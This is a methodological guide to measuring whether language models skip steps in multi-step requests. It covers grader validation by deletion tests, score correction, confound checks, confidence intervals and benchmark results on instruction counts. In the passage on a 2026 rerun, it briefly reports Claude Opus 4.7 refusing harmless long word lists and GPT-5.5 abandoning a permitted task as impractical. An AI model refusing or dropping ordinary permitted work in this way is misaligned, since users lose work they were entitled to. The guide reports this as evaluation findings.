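1. Collect 100 or more answers from the models under test, and have people confirm that each one contains every step.
2. Copy each answer and delete the output of one step, varying whether it is the first, a middle or the last.
3. Read each copy to make sure that the step is really gone and that the rest still reads naturally.
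4. Grade the originals and the copies in random order, with the same prompt and settings as in the real evaluation.
5. Count how many copies the grader fails, which are the deletions it catches, and how many originals it fails, which are false alarms.

The originals are essential, because a grader that failed everything would catch every deletion.

Checking the copies takes more work than one might expect. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In many of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. If someone deletes a title but leaves the heading "Title:" above an empty line, the grader can tell unusually easily that the title is missing. If a later paragraph still mentions the title, the grader might be right to pass the answer.

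Some harder copies are also worth including. In a few, the evaluator could replace the deleted step with a false statement that the step was done, as in the eviction notice. In others, they could replace it with a related output the user didn't ask for, such as a second summary instead of a title.

Deletions are only a substitute for real omissions. A model that skips a step may write an answer that reads smoothly without it, or ask the user for information it already has. Fox and colleagues found that settings chosen on their edited notes did not carry over to real ones. One grader gave full marks to at least 90% of the complete notes in their test, but to only 56% of the real notes in which reviewers had found no errors. Testing a grader on a few dozen real incomplete answers, marked by people, would show whether it has the same problem with skipped steps.

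### Correcting the score

Once the evaluator knows how often the grader is wrong, they can correct the all-steps rate. Let $\theta$ be the true share of complete answers, $s$ the share of complete answers that the grader passes and $f$ the share of incomplete answers that it passes. The share it passes overall is then

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

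This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, developed in epidemiology in 1978 to correct the measured frequency of a disease for errors in the test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders and adds confidence intervals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way as here.

SeqEval's grader passed 88% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. Suppose that a deletion test had shown that this grader passes 98% of complete answers and 40% of incomplete ones. These two error rates are invented, but with them the corrected rate would be

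$$\theta = \frac{0.88 - 0.40}{0.98 - 0.40} = \frac{0.48}{0.58} \approx 0.83$$

The pass rate of the Alpaca-tuned Llama-3-8B would drop from 83.4% to about 75%. The gap between the two models would grow from under 5 points to about 8, because a lenient grader makes models look more alike than they are.

Errors in the estimates of $s$ and $f$ carry over into the corrected rate. If the grader passed 40 out of 100 incomplete answers, the true value of $f$ could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, which would put the corrected rate between 0.85 and 0.79. The evaluator should report that range, along with the uncertainty from the test answers.

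The deletion test may overestimate $f$. It removes one step from each answer, but some real answers lack two or three, and a grader probably catches those more often. If so, the correction makes the model look worse than it is.

The formula becomes unreliable when the grader passes complete and incomplete answers at similar rates. If it passed 98% of the complete answers and 90% of the incomplete ones, an observed rate of 88% would give a corrected rate of −25%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with $1/(s-f)^2$, so halving $s-f$ roughly quadruples the variance. An evaluator in this position needs a better grader, because the correction can't supply information missing from the marks.

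The same paper warns against using one set of error rates for several models. A grader may be more lenient with one model's style than another's, and the corrected scores can then put the models in the wrong order. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that a small difference in leniency is enough. In its example, 65% of a new system's answers are good, compared with 63% of the old system's. The grader passes 90% of the old system's good answers, 87% of the new system's, and 5% of the bad answers from both. The new system then appears to be a quarter of a percentage point worse. Anyone comparing two models should therefore run the deletion test on answers from each model and correct their scores separately.

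## Ruling out other reasons for a missing step

A step can be missing for reasons that have little to do with the query having several steps. For example, the software may have cut the answer off, or the model may be unable to do the step. Six checks cover the usual causes, starting with the test set-up because one wrong setting can spoil every answer.

### Six checks, in order

The output limit is the maximum number of tokens that the software lets a model produce. An answer that reaches it usually stops mid-sentence, has no end marker, and is missing steps at the end. Most services also return a code that gives the reason for stopping. An evaluator can confirm the cause by raising the limit and running the query again. Reasoning models need extra room because many services count hidden reasoning towards the limit. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) measured how many word-replacement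 rules GPT-4o mini could apply at once. He set the limit to the model's maximum of 16,384 tokens and left out tasks whose correct answer wouldn't fit.

Some answers are short for reasons other than the token limit. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models for texts of up to 8,192 words, with a limit of 65,536 tokens or the model's own maximum. The models often stopped far too early anyway. A higher limit wouldn't lengthen such answers, so any steps they lack are real omissions. The researchers also excluded empty answers, about 0.1% per model. An empty answer omits every step, so a test of skipped steps should exclude it only if the service failed.

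Another possible reason for a missing step is the chat template, the fixed wording and markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. A model learns a particular template during tuning and may behave oddly with another. For their translation experiments, Hu and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B with Alpaca's template and Llama-3-8B with Tulu's, so running both with the same template would put one at a disadvantage. The sign of a wrong template is that the model also has trouble with one-step requests. Its replies may continue the user's message, invent the user's next one or contain stray markers. The evaluator should print the exact text that reaches the model and compare it with the template used in tuning.

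Stop strings cause a similar problem that is harder to spot. Evaluators sometimes set the software to stop at a certain string so that the model doesn't write a new request for itself. Alpaca's template marks its sections with three hash signs, which many models also use for headings. If the software stops at those hash signs, an answer with a heading above its second step will end after the first step. It will look finished and be well under the length limit.

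The third check is whether the model can do the step at all. The evaluator requests the step in a separate message, with the same material and wording. If the step depends on the one before it, the message should include a correct result for that earlier step. If the model usually fails here too, the multi-step query isn't the cause. The test in *When Instructions Multiply* leaves out constraints that models rarely met even when given only one at a time.

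A model that refuses a step usually says that it can't or won't do it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) sorted replies into seven kinds, including refusals, requests for clarification and attempts at an answer. Labelling each missing step in this way separates refusals from silent omissions. However, a model's claim that it can't do something is weak evidence that it really can't, since Zhang and colleagues found models that falsely claimed to be unable to follow a length instruction. Refusals belong in the total of missing steps, because the user didn't get the step either way, but they should also be counted separately.

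An ambiguous request may lead several models to leave out the same step, or to ask what the user meant. "Summarise the report and translate it into German" could mean translating either the summary or the whole report. Two people who haven't seen any answers should each read the query and list the outputs they think the user wants. If their lists differ, the evaluator rewrites the query and runs it again.

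Finally, the model may have done a step silently. If a user writes "convert these prices to euros and tell me which is lowest", the model may convert the prices but reply with only the lowest one. A correct final result that depends on the missing step suggests this. In this example the evaluator still can't be sure, because the lowest price is the same in any currency. A clearer request, such as "write out the prices in euros, then say which is lowest", can show whether the wording was the problem. It shouldn't use labelled entries like SIFo's, because they remind the model of every step.

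### Alone, together and one per turn

The main control is to give the model the same steps in three ways. The evaluator first asks for each step alone in a new conversation, then for all the steps in one message, and then for one step per turn in a single conversation. The source text, model version, settings and grading must stay the same. Steps that don't depend on each other give the clearest results, because a dependent step starts from a correct earlier result when it is asked alone, but from the model's own result, which may be wrong, in the other two formats.

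| Alone | Together | One per turn | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The model handles these queries |
| Low | Low | Low | The model can't do a step or refuses it, or the template is wrong |
| High | Low | High | Putting the requests in one message causes the failure |
| High | Low | Low | Earlier tasks or a longer text interfere, however they arrive |
| High | High | Low | The conversation format is wrong, or the model loses track of earlier turns |
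| Low | High | High or low | The other steps help, for instance by showing what kind of answer the user wants |

Laban and colleagues made a similar comparison with 15 models and 600 instructions. Each model received an instruction whole, as a bulleted list in one message, or in pieces over several turns. Scores with the list averaged 95.1% of those with the whole instruction, but performance fell by 39% when the pieces arrived over several turns.

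Multi-step queries won't necessarily go badly when the user sends one step per turn. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, most of the pieces were details of a single task, so the models had to guess at missing facts and often stuck with their guesses. When the researchers instead split a translation into a few sentences per turn, neither of the two models they tested got worse. A step that is a complete request is more like those sentences. If a model does badly with one step per turn, the evaluator should check whether the later messages still make sense and whether the model has the material it needs to answer them.

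A model can also do better when it receives the tasks together. In a test by Son and colleagues, the 2023 version of GPT-4 got every task in an item right 42.9% of the time when it received them together, and 30.8% when each task had its own call, with earlier results carried forward. They read 107 cases in which GPT-4 succeeded only with the tasks together. In a quarter of these, it had given no answer in the separate call, apparently because none seemed possible, but chose one when another task followed. Over half showed no clear pattern. On free-form tasks such as translation and summarising, GPT-4 did no better with the tasks together, and most of the smaller models did worse.

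Even the pattern high, low, high needs careful interpretation when the requests all apply to the same output. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under a maximum length 99% and 97% of the time when that was the only style rule. With five more rules, they did so 20% and 2% of the time. Kutomanov points out that we can't tell from such figures whether the drop comes from a limit of the model or from the combined task being harder. One of the added rules was to include the MIT licence notice, whose long sentences may have produced many of the overlong lines. Steps with their own outputs mostly avoid this problem, since asking for a title doesn't make a translation harder.

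### A worked diagnosis

All the figures in this example are invented. An evaluator has 200 queries, each of which asks a model to translate a short notice, find the date in it, name its topic and write a headline. When the model receives each step alone, it gets them right at rates of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.90. If the failures were independent, the model would get all four right in this share of queries:

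$$0.97 \times 0.95 \times 0.96 \times 0.90 \approx 0.80$$

When it receives the steps together, the rate is 0.58, which is 116 queries instead of about 159.

The gap of 22 points is only a rough estimate, because failures may cluster in the same queries. With these four rates, the model could get all four steps right alone in anywhere from 78% to 90% of queries. The evaluator can find the actual share by matching the results query by query:

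| | All right together | Not all right together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right alone | 112 | 58 | 170 |
| Not all right alone | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

When each step was asked separately, the model got all four right in 170 queries, or 85%. Putting the steps together in a single message lowered that by 27 points, to 58%. With one step per turn, it completes 83%, so the single message is the likely cause of the missing steps.

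Matching also identifies the 58 answers most worth reading. In 16, every step is present but at least one is wrong, and in the other 42 a step is missing. Nine of those 42 reached the output limit, six followed another reading of an ambiguous query, and three contained a refusal. The remaining 24 left out a clear request without comment. Some of these may be chance failures, and running the steps alone a second time would show how often the model fails a query it passed before.

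A higher limit and clearer wording might fix 15 of the answers. Even if all 15 passed, the pass rate would rise only to 131 out of 200, or about 66%, still far below 85%. The evaluator should make both changes and rerun all three versions, since the new wording could affect other answers.

In *When Instructions Multiply*, multiplying the rates at which real models met each constraint alone gave an estimate of the all-correct rate that was off by an average of 21 points with five constraints and 34 points with ten. The estimate was off by only 4 and 2 points when the rates came from the same constraints given together. So the models in that test met each constraint less often when there were others, and the clustering of failures within answers mattered little. Steps may behave differently from constraints, which is another reason to match the results.

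### How precise the results are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the queries in a test as a sample from all the queries that an evaluator could have written. If a model completes a share $p$ of $n$ independent queries, the standard error, which measures how much $p$ would vary between such samples, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval is $p \pm 1.96 \times SE$. For 0.58 with 200 queries, the margin is 0.068, or about 7 points, so the interval runs from 51% to 65%.

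In Hu and colleagues' repeat-and-answer test, the Alpaca-tuned Llama-3-8B did both steps in 27 of 100 replies, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 36% under the normal approximation. This approximation works badly near 0% and 100%. Meta's own version of the model did both steps in 97 of 100 replies, and the same formula puts the upper end of its interval slightly over 100%. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, gives 92% to 99%.

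Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor way to compare the models. The Alpaca-tuned Mistral-7B scored 45%, with an interval of 35% to 55%, which slightly overlaps the interval for Llama-3-8B. But their scores differ by 18 points, with a margin of 13 points even if we treat the two sets of replies as unrelated, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

When two models answer the same queries, a paired test is usually more precise, because both tend to find the same queries hard. Let $n_A$ be the number of queries that only model A completes, and $n_B$ the number that only model B completes. The difference between their rates is $(n_B - n_A)/n$, with standard error

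$$SE_{paired} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_A + n_B - \frac{(n_B - n_A)^2}{n}}$$

In another invented example, model A completes 116 of 200 queries and model B completes 130. An unpaired comparison gives a difference of 7 points with a margin of 9.5 points, which is inconclusive. If only A completed 10 of the queries and only B completed 24, the paired margin is 5.6 points, and the interval no longer includes zero. McNemar's test, which uses only those 34 queries, gives a p-value of about 0.02. In the worked diagnosis, the paired-margin formula gives a margin of about 7 points on the 27-point loss.

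Testing many pairs of models can produce differences by chance. Six models make 15 pairs, so with a 5% error rate we would expect 0.75 false differences even if all six were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and corrects for this.

Small differences need many queries. Miller gives a formula for the number required, which for one answer per query from each model is

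$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, v}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference that the evaluator wants to detect 80% of the time, and $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a query. In the invented comparison, $v$ is about 0.165. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 520 queries, and detecting a difference of 3 points would take more than 1,400.

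### Four steps are not four observations

The 800 steps in the worked diagnosis give a less precise step rate than 800 steps from separate queries would, because marks from the same query are related. When Son and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, results for tasks in the same item were related even when the tasks didn't depend on each other. The odds ratio was 2.64 for these independent tasks and 8.44 for dependent ones, where 1 means no relation.

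Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats all the marks from one query as a group. If each query has $k$ steps and the marks of two steps in the same query have an average correlation of $\rho$, the result is approximately

$$SE_{clustered} = SE \times \sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For a step rate of 86% over 800 steps, the simple formula gives a margin of 2.4 points. With $\rho = 0.3$ the margin is 3.3 points, and with $\rho = 1$ it is 4.8, the same as for 200 single-step queries. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one.

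Different wordings of a query, different orders of its steps and repeated runs also belong in the same group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, keeping all paraphrases of a question together. It also cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so a true margin of error of 7 points would be reported as 3 or 4. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles both paired and clustered comparisons.

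Running each query several times reduces the noise from a model's random choice of words, but not from the choice of queries. In Miller's example, a second run of each query cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is a poor substitute because it can change how the model behaves. Laban and colleagues still found some variation between runs at a temperature of zero.

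### What to report

A report of results should state:

- the model version, chat template, stop strings, output limit and temperature
- the number of queries, steps per query, wordings and runs
- how many answers were empty, reached the limit, contained a refusal or asked for clarification, and how the evaluator counted them
- the results for the steps alone, together and one per turn, matched by query
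- the all-steps and all-correct rates with 95% intervals, and step rates with clustered errors
- paired differences between models, with their intervals and the number of comparisons
- who or what marked the answers, and the measured error rates of any model grader

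## How completion changes as a query asks for more

The Alpaca-tuned Llama-3-8B left most two-step queries incomplete, while Meta's own version of the same model did both steps almost every time. A model of that size can therefore handle two steps, so the amount of work can't explain the failure. If a query asks for ten or twenty steps, a model might skip some because there is too much to do, and more multi-step training examples might not fix that.

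Most of the evidence on this question comes from tests that count constraints or other small rules rather than steps. *When Instructions Multiply* states that its tests exclude procedures such as summarising a text and then analysing it. Any conclusion about steps drawn from its results, or from those of the similar tests below, is therefore an inference.

### One to ten constraints

*When Instructions Multiply* uses two tests. In ManyIFEval, a model gets one of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well, with one to ten constraints drawn from 15 types. In StyleMBPP, it writes a short Python program for one of 500 problems while following one to six style rules. Programs check every constraint in both tests. The tasks stay the same as the number of constraints grows, so harder tasks can't explain a drop in completion.

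The table shows five of the ten models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. A flawless answer meets every constraint. The last column is the one-constraint rate raised to the tenth power, which shows the effect of compounding alone.

| Model | Flawless, 1 constraint | Flawless, 5 | Flawless, 10 | Share of single constraints met, 10 | Expected flawless, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% | about 100% |
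| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 93% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 71% | 38% | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 32% | 2% | 72% | 14% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet still meets 93% of the constraints, but its flawless rate halves. Of the 47 points it loses, about 35 come from compounding and the other 12 from meeting each constraint less often (93% of the time, down from 95%). GPT-4o loses 73 points, about 40 from compounding and 33 from meeting each constraint less often. These splits are rough because the constraints differ in difficulty. When given only one constraint, GPT-4o always included a title if asked for one, but hit an exact character count only 62% of the time.

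In StyleMBPP, GPT-4o followed 93% of the rules when given one and 94% when given six. The share of responses that followed every rule still fell from 93% to 68%, so this share can drop steeply just because each added rule is another chance to fail, even if the model follows each rule as reliably as before.

The share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as the number of style rules grew. The models broke more of the rules but still did the main task, which is a good reason to treat missed constraints separately from missed steps.

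Reasoning helped with the writing tasks. At ten constraints, o3-mini's flawless rate was 53% with low reasoning effort and 78% with high effort. Since the model was the same, its training can't explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 also did better than DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the reasoning stage, which reached 19%, possibly because R1 goes through the constraints one by one in its reasoning before it writes.

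The number of constraints is also enough to predict the flawless rate fairly well. The researchers fitted a logistic curve, which gives the flawless rate $P$ for $n$ constraints as

$$P(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bn)}}$$

with $a$ and $b$ estimated from test results. Its predictions for new combinations of constraints were within about 10 percentage points of the real rates. About 500 answers were enough to fit it for ManyIFEval, or 50 for each number of constraints.

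The curve was less reliable for prompts longer than those used to fit it. When it was fitted to data on up to five constraints, its predictions for ten constraints were off by 15 points on average, compared with 3 points when the data went up to nine. An evaluator could fit the same curve to the all-steps rate, but couldn't reliably predict the rate for ten steps from results for two and three.

### Hundreds of words in one report

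Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much longer lists of requests in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* Their test, IFScale, asks a model to write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words, and a program checks for each word. They ran it on 20 models, five times at each list length, and repeated a request if the model refused, returned only a list or wrote something incoherent.

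The table shows the share of the words that six of the models included, with the approximate number of words in brackets.

| Model | 50 requested | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% (50) | 98.4% (98) | 84.8% (212) | 68.9% (345) |
| o3, high effort | 99.6% (50) | 98.2% (98) | 97.8% (245) | 62.8% (314) |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8% (49) | 95.4% (95) | 74.0% (185) | 48.9% (245) |
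| GPT-4o | 82.8% (41) | 49.0% (49) | 22.2% (56) | 15.4% (77) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.0% (39) | 43.4% (43) | 16.6% (42) | 8.5% (43) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.4% (27) | 27.2% (27) | 9.3% (23) | 6.7% (34) |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 declined at a steady rate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fell steeply at first and then levelled off, which they call exponential decay.

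The numbers in brackets suggest a simpler description of the third shape, at least for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It included about 40 of the words whether the prompt asked for 50 or 500. Its response time stayed between 9 and 12 seconds, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 17 seconds with ten words to 72 seconds with 500, of which it included about 264. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have written a report of its usual length each time and included as many words as fit. If so, it left words out because it usually writes short reports, and it may not have lost track of the list.

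Answer length probably limited o3 as well. When the prompt asked it to include 500 words from a list, its reports were only about 1,500 tokens long, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

Most errors were omissions. With 500 required words, they made up about 86% of the errors for o3 with high effort and 97% for Llama 4 Scout. The rest were near misses, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability".

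Models were more likely to omit words late in the list, but mainly when the list was of medium length. With 100 words, GPT-4.1 mini made 3.4 times as many errors in the last third of the list as in the first. With 500, the ratio was 1.6. In nearly all the models, the ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 words, and with only a few words, position made almost no difference. This effect therefore does not easily explain why a model skips the last step of a three-step query.

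*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun of the original test by Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Arize first repeated the test on three of the older models and got similar curves, with differences growing to about 10 points at 500 words. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000.

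OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. It included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, except for one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began leaving out words when lists reached about 750, and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words in a list of 5,000.

These models also failed in new ways. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused long lists, apparently because some combinations of harmless words triggered a safety filter. On lists of more than 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that a coherent report with so many required words wasn't practical. An evaluator who counted only missing words would mistake all three failures for forgetting.

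The rerun has few answers for some models, including only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in total, but even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion for ordinary queries. If a model can include 500 requested words in one report, trouble keeping track of three requests is unlikely to be why it skips the third of three steps.

### No flawless answers at 80 rules

One result seems to contradict this. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were the same every time: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules, and a program checked them.

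| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The figures are flawless rates, and at 120 and 160 rules they were zero for every model. This sounds like a collapse, but a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would write a flawless essay in fewer than 2% of cases:

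$$0.95^{80} \approx 0.017$$

A model can therefore have a flawless rate of zero even if its essays follow about 76 of the 80 rules. The rate would also be zero if they followed only 20, so it can't show whether models follow a smaller share of the rules when given 160 instead of 80.

Still, compounding can't explain the whole decline. Claude Sonnet 5's flawless rate of 93.8% with ten rules corresponds to about 99.4% reliability per rule. At that level, we would expect flawless rates of 88% with 20 rules, 77% with 40 and 60% with 80, but the actual rates were 75%, 24% and zero. The added rules were also easier on average, since most concerned a single word, so the expected rates should be higher, if anything.

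Eliav checked whether this change in the mix of rules mattered by scoring only the five fixed rules. The flawless rate still fell to almost nothing by 80 rules, even though the models could usually follow each of these five when there were only ten rules. This is strong evidence against compounding as the main cause, because a model that followed each of five rules 95% of the time would follow all five in 77% of its essays.

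The most likely reason is that the rules conflict. A short essay has little room for dozens of required words, so a model that fits them all in may exceed the word limit or need another paragraph. IFScale's reports have no word limit, which could explain why models from the same year do so much better on IFScale. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) likewise concluded in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that growing conflict between instructions is an important reason for the decline in their test of up to ten instructions.

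Steps with separate outputs avoid most of this competition, unless the user also limits the length of the whole answer. A request such as "Translate this, summarise it and suggest three titles, all in 100 words" could produce the same kind of failure as in Eliav's essays, so the evaluator should leave such limits out of a test of skipped steps.

When 40 or more rules were written as prose or in a table, Gemini 3.5 Flash often omitted the essay it was asked to write and returned only the end of what looked like a check of the rules. Eliav also varied whether the rules were in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message lowered the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash followed by 8.7 percentage points but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's share by 6.6. A difference of this size between two models could therefore come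 from where the evaluator put the rules.

### Rules that don't compete

Kutomanov used a word replacement task to measure the effect of the number of rules when there are no such conflicts between them. The model receives a meaningless series of common nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and has to copy the text while making every replacement. Following one rule never makes another harder to satisfy, and a program can determine the correct word at every position. The results cover 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with 642,430 replacements in total.

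The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number of rules fell to 18 or 19. Answers at these limits can still contain errors. If each of 37 rules applied only once and the failures were independent, a 95% success rate per replacement would give a perfect copy about 15% of the time. A rule is also a far smaller request than a step, so the result doesn't mean that the model could complete 37 tasks such as translating, summarising and classifying.

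The experiment is more useful for separating things that usually increase together. A longer list of requests normally means a longer answer too, and Kutomanov estimated the effect of each on the log-odds of a correct replacement, which for a probability $p$ is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Doubling the number of rules lowered the log-odds by 0.43, enough to take a model from 95% to about 92.5%, with the length of the text, the position in the answer and the share of words to replace all held constant. Position in the answer mattered much more. The model was steady for roughly the first 80 to 600 words of its answer, depending on the length of the text. After that, each doubling of the position lowered the log-odds by 2.67, enough to take a model from 95% to 57%.

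Being far into a long answer hurt GPT-4o mini's performance much more than having a long list of rules did. Kutomanov suggests that the rules, which come at the start of the prompt, become harder to use as the model gets further from them, but hasn't tested this. If the same is true of steps, a query with two long steps could be harder to complete than one with six short steps.

Everyday instructions rarely allow such a clean comparison. *AGENTIF* (2025) found that models generally did worse on AI agent instructions that were longer or had more constraints. Longer instructions also tend to contain more constraints, so this finding doesn't show which of the two is responsible for the decline.

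### When asking for more helps

Son and colleagues tested tasks instead of constraints, and some models did better when given several tasks at once. Their benchmark, MTI Bench, has 25 kinds of query with 200 examples of each. Every query combines two or three tasks from existing datasets, such as finding a fact in a passage and then using it in a calculation. The table shows how often three of the 11 models got every task in a query right when the tasks were sent in separate calls and when they were sent in one message.

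| Model | Kind of tasks | Separate calls | One message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Dependent | 25.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Independent | 35.7% | 42.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Dependent | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Independent | 9.4% | 20.0% |
| Tulu-30B | Dependent | 8.2% | 1.5% |
| Tulu-30B | Independent | 5.4% | 4.4% |

The paper reports that GPT-4 improved by up to 12.4%, but this is the difference between its 43.2% on dependent tasks and its 30.8% average across dependent and independent tasks in separate calls. When each kind of task is compared separately, GPT-4 gained 17.4 points on dependent tasks and 6.8 on independent ones.

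A later request can show what kind of answer an earlier one needs. Suppose a user asks "Who signed the contract? How old was that person?" The second question implies that the answer to the first is one person. Given only the first question, a model might name a company, list several people or answer that the text doesn't identify the signer.

To test this, Son and colleagues asked four models to do only the first task, but also showed them the instruction or the material for the second. Accuracy on the first task rose in 12 of 16 comparisons, mostly by a point or two. With dependent tasks, seeing the second instruction helped all four models, and Tulu-13B improved from 15.7% to 25.3%. With independent tasks, it made three of the four slightly worse. This fits the explanation, although most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

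The gain is therefore unlikely to carry over to a query such as "translate this article and suggest a title", where the second step gives almost no information about the first. This fits GPT-4's results on translation and summarising, where it gained nothing from being given the tasks together. Part of the gain on the main benchmark may also come from the scoring, which accepted only an exact match inside a labelled tag. A second task that makes the model give one short answer would raise that score even if its understanding stayed the same.

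MTI Bench shows that adding a task doesn't always make the others harder, but it stops at three tasks, so it doesn't contradict the declines at 40 or 80 rules. Results on longer queries also suggest that adding tasks needn't reduce completion. On SeqEval, the rate at which models completed every step barely changed between two and five tasks, and when Li and colleagues put ten science questions in one prompt, models seldom left any out.

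When a current model skips a step in a query with two to five short steps, the number of steps probably doesn't explain it. The training data, the query's wording and the causes covered by the previous section's checks are all more likely explanations. This conclusion is less well supported when each step needs a page of text.

### Long answers

LongGenBench, a benchmark that Kutomanov describes in detail, comes closest to counting skipped steps in long answers. The model has to write a text made of many similar parts, such as a diary with an entry for every week of a year or a description of every floor of a skyscraper. Each part requires its own visible output, so the share of parts the model writes is much like a step rate.

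Qwen2-72B, an open model from 2024, wrote 94.3% of the parts when the task required about 16,000 tokens, but only 66.2% when it required about 32,000. The longer version also has more parts, such as a diary entry for every day instead of every week, or 300 floors instead of 100. The test therefore can't show whether the model stopped because there were too many parts or because the answer had become too long. About 45% of the long answers also degenerated into repetition.

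The prompts also gave seven facts to include in particular parts, such as a birthday in the entry for a certain date. In the 16,000-token version, Qwen2-72B wrote 94% of the parts but met only 24.0% of these requirements, so a response can have a high step rate and still lack much of the required content. Compliance started to drop noticeably after about 4,000 tokens.

Models can stop early even when a query has only one step, as some did in LIFEBENCH when asked to write a single text. A model that writes two of five requested essays and then stops may have the same problem. If so, asking for fewer essays would help only because the answer would be shorter.

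Models seem more likely to miss requirements at the end of an answer, even when the answer isn't very long. Kutomanov summarises a 2026 experiment by Mittal that combined constraints on form with tasks such as chains of arithmetic problems. Compliance fell most for constraints that applied at the end of the answer, by up to 50%, and hardly fell for bans on certain content. Repeating the constraint at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%, so in those cases the model was able to follow it. The same repetition is an easy test for a skipped last step, provided that the evaluator reports the result separately, since the original query didn't include the reminder.

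To find out whether the number of steps or the length of the answer causes omissions, an evaluator can vary the two separately:

| | About 400 words in total | About 1,600 words in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 200 words each | 800 words each |
| 8 steps | 50 words each | 200 words each |

The evaluator should choose independent tasks that the model can do alone at the requested length, and rotate their order. Models often miss length targets, so the evaluator also needs to count the words they write. If omissions appear only in the two 1,600-word cells, length is the likely cause. If they appear only in the two eight-step cells, the number of steps is the likely cause, but the evaluator should compare completion rates per step before concluding that the model gets overloaded.

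## Adding multi-step examples to the training data

An evaluator can test the data hypothesis by counting the steps that the training examples request, which shows whether multi-step examples are lacking. The evaluator can also retrain the same base model with multi-step examples and see whether it skips fewer steps. Retraining shows whether such examples help, but the model could improve with them even if something else had caused its failures.

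### Counting steps in a training set

Hu and colleagues based the hypothesis only on Alpaca's 175 seed tasks, where they noticed no multi-step queries. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of $n$ examples contains no multi-step query, the true share is probably below $3/n$. For 175 examples that is 1.7%, which would still allow almost 900 multi-step queries among the 52,000 generated examples. This limit is only a rough guide, because the seeds aren't a random sample of the generated examples. A few hundred multi-step examples could matter, since training on 30 dialogues noticeably improved the LIMA model's conversations.

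A better audit samples the training set itself:

1. Draw about 500 examples at random. If the set contains conversations, draw single user messages, because tasks spread over several messages don't make a multi-step query.
2. Cover the response and list the steps that the message requests, leaving out constraints and anything with no visible output.
3. Uncover the response and mark which of those steps it contains.
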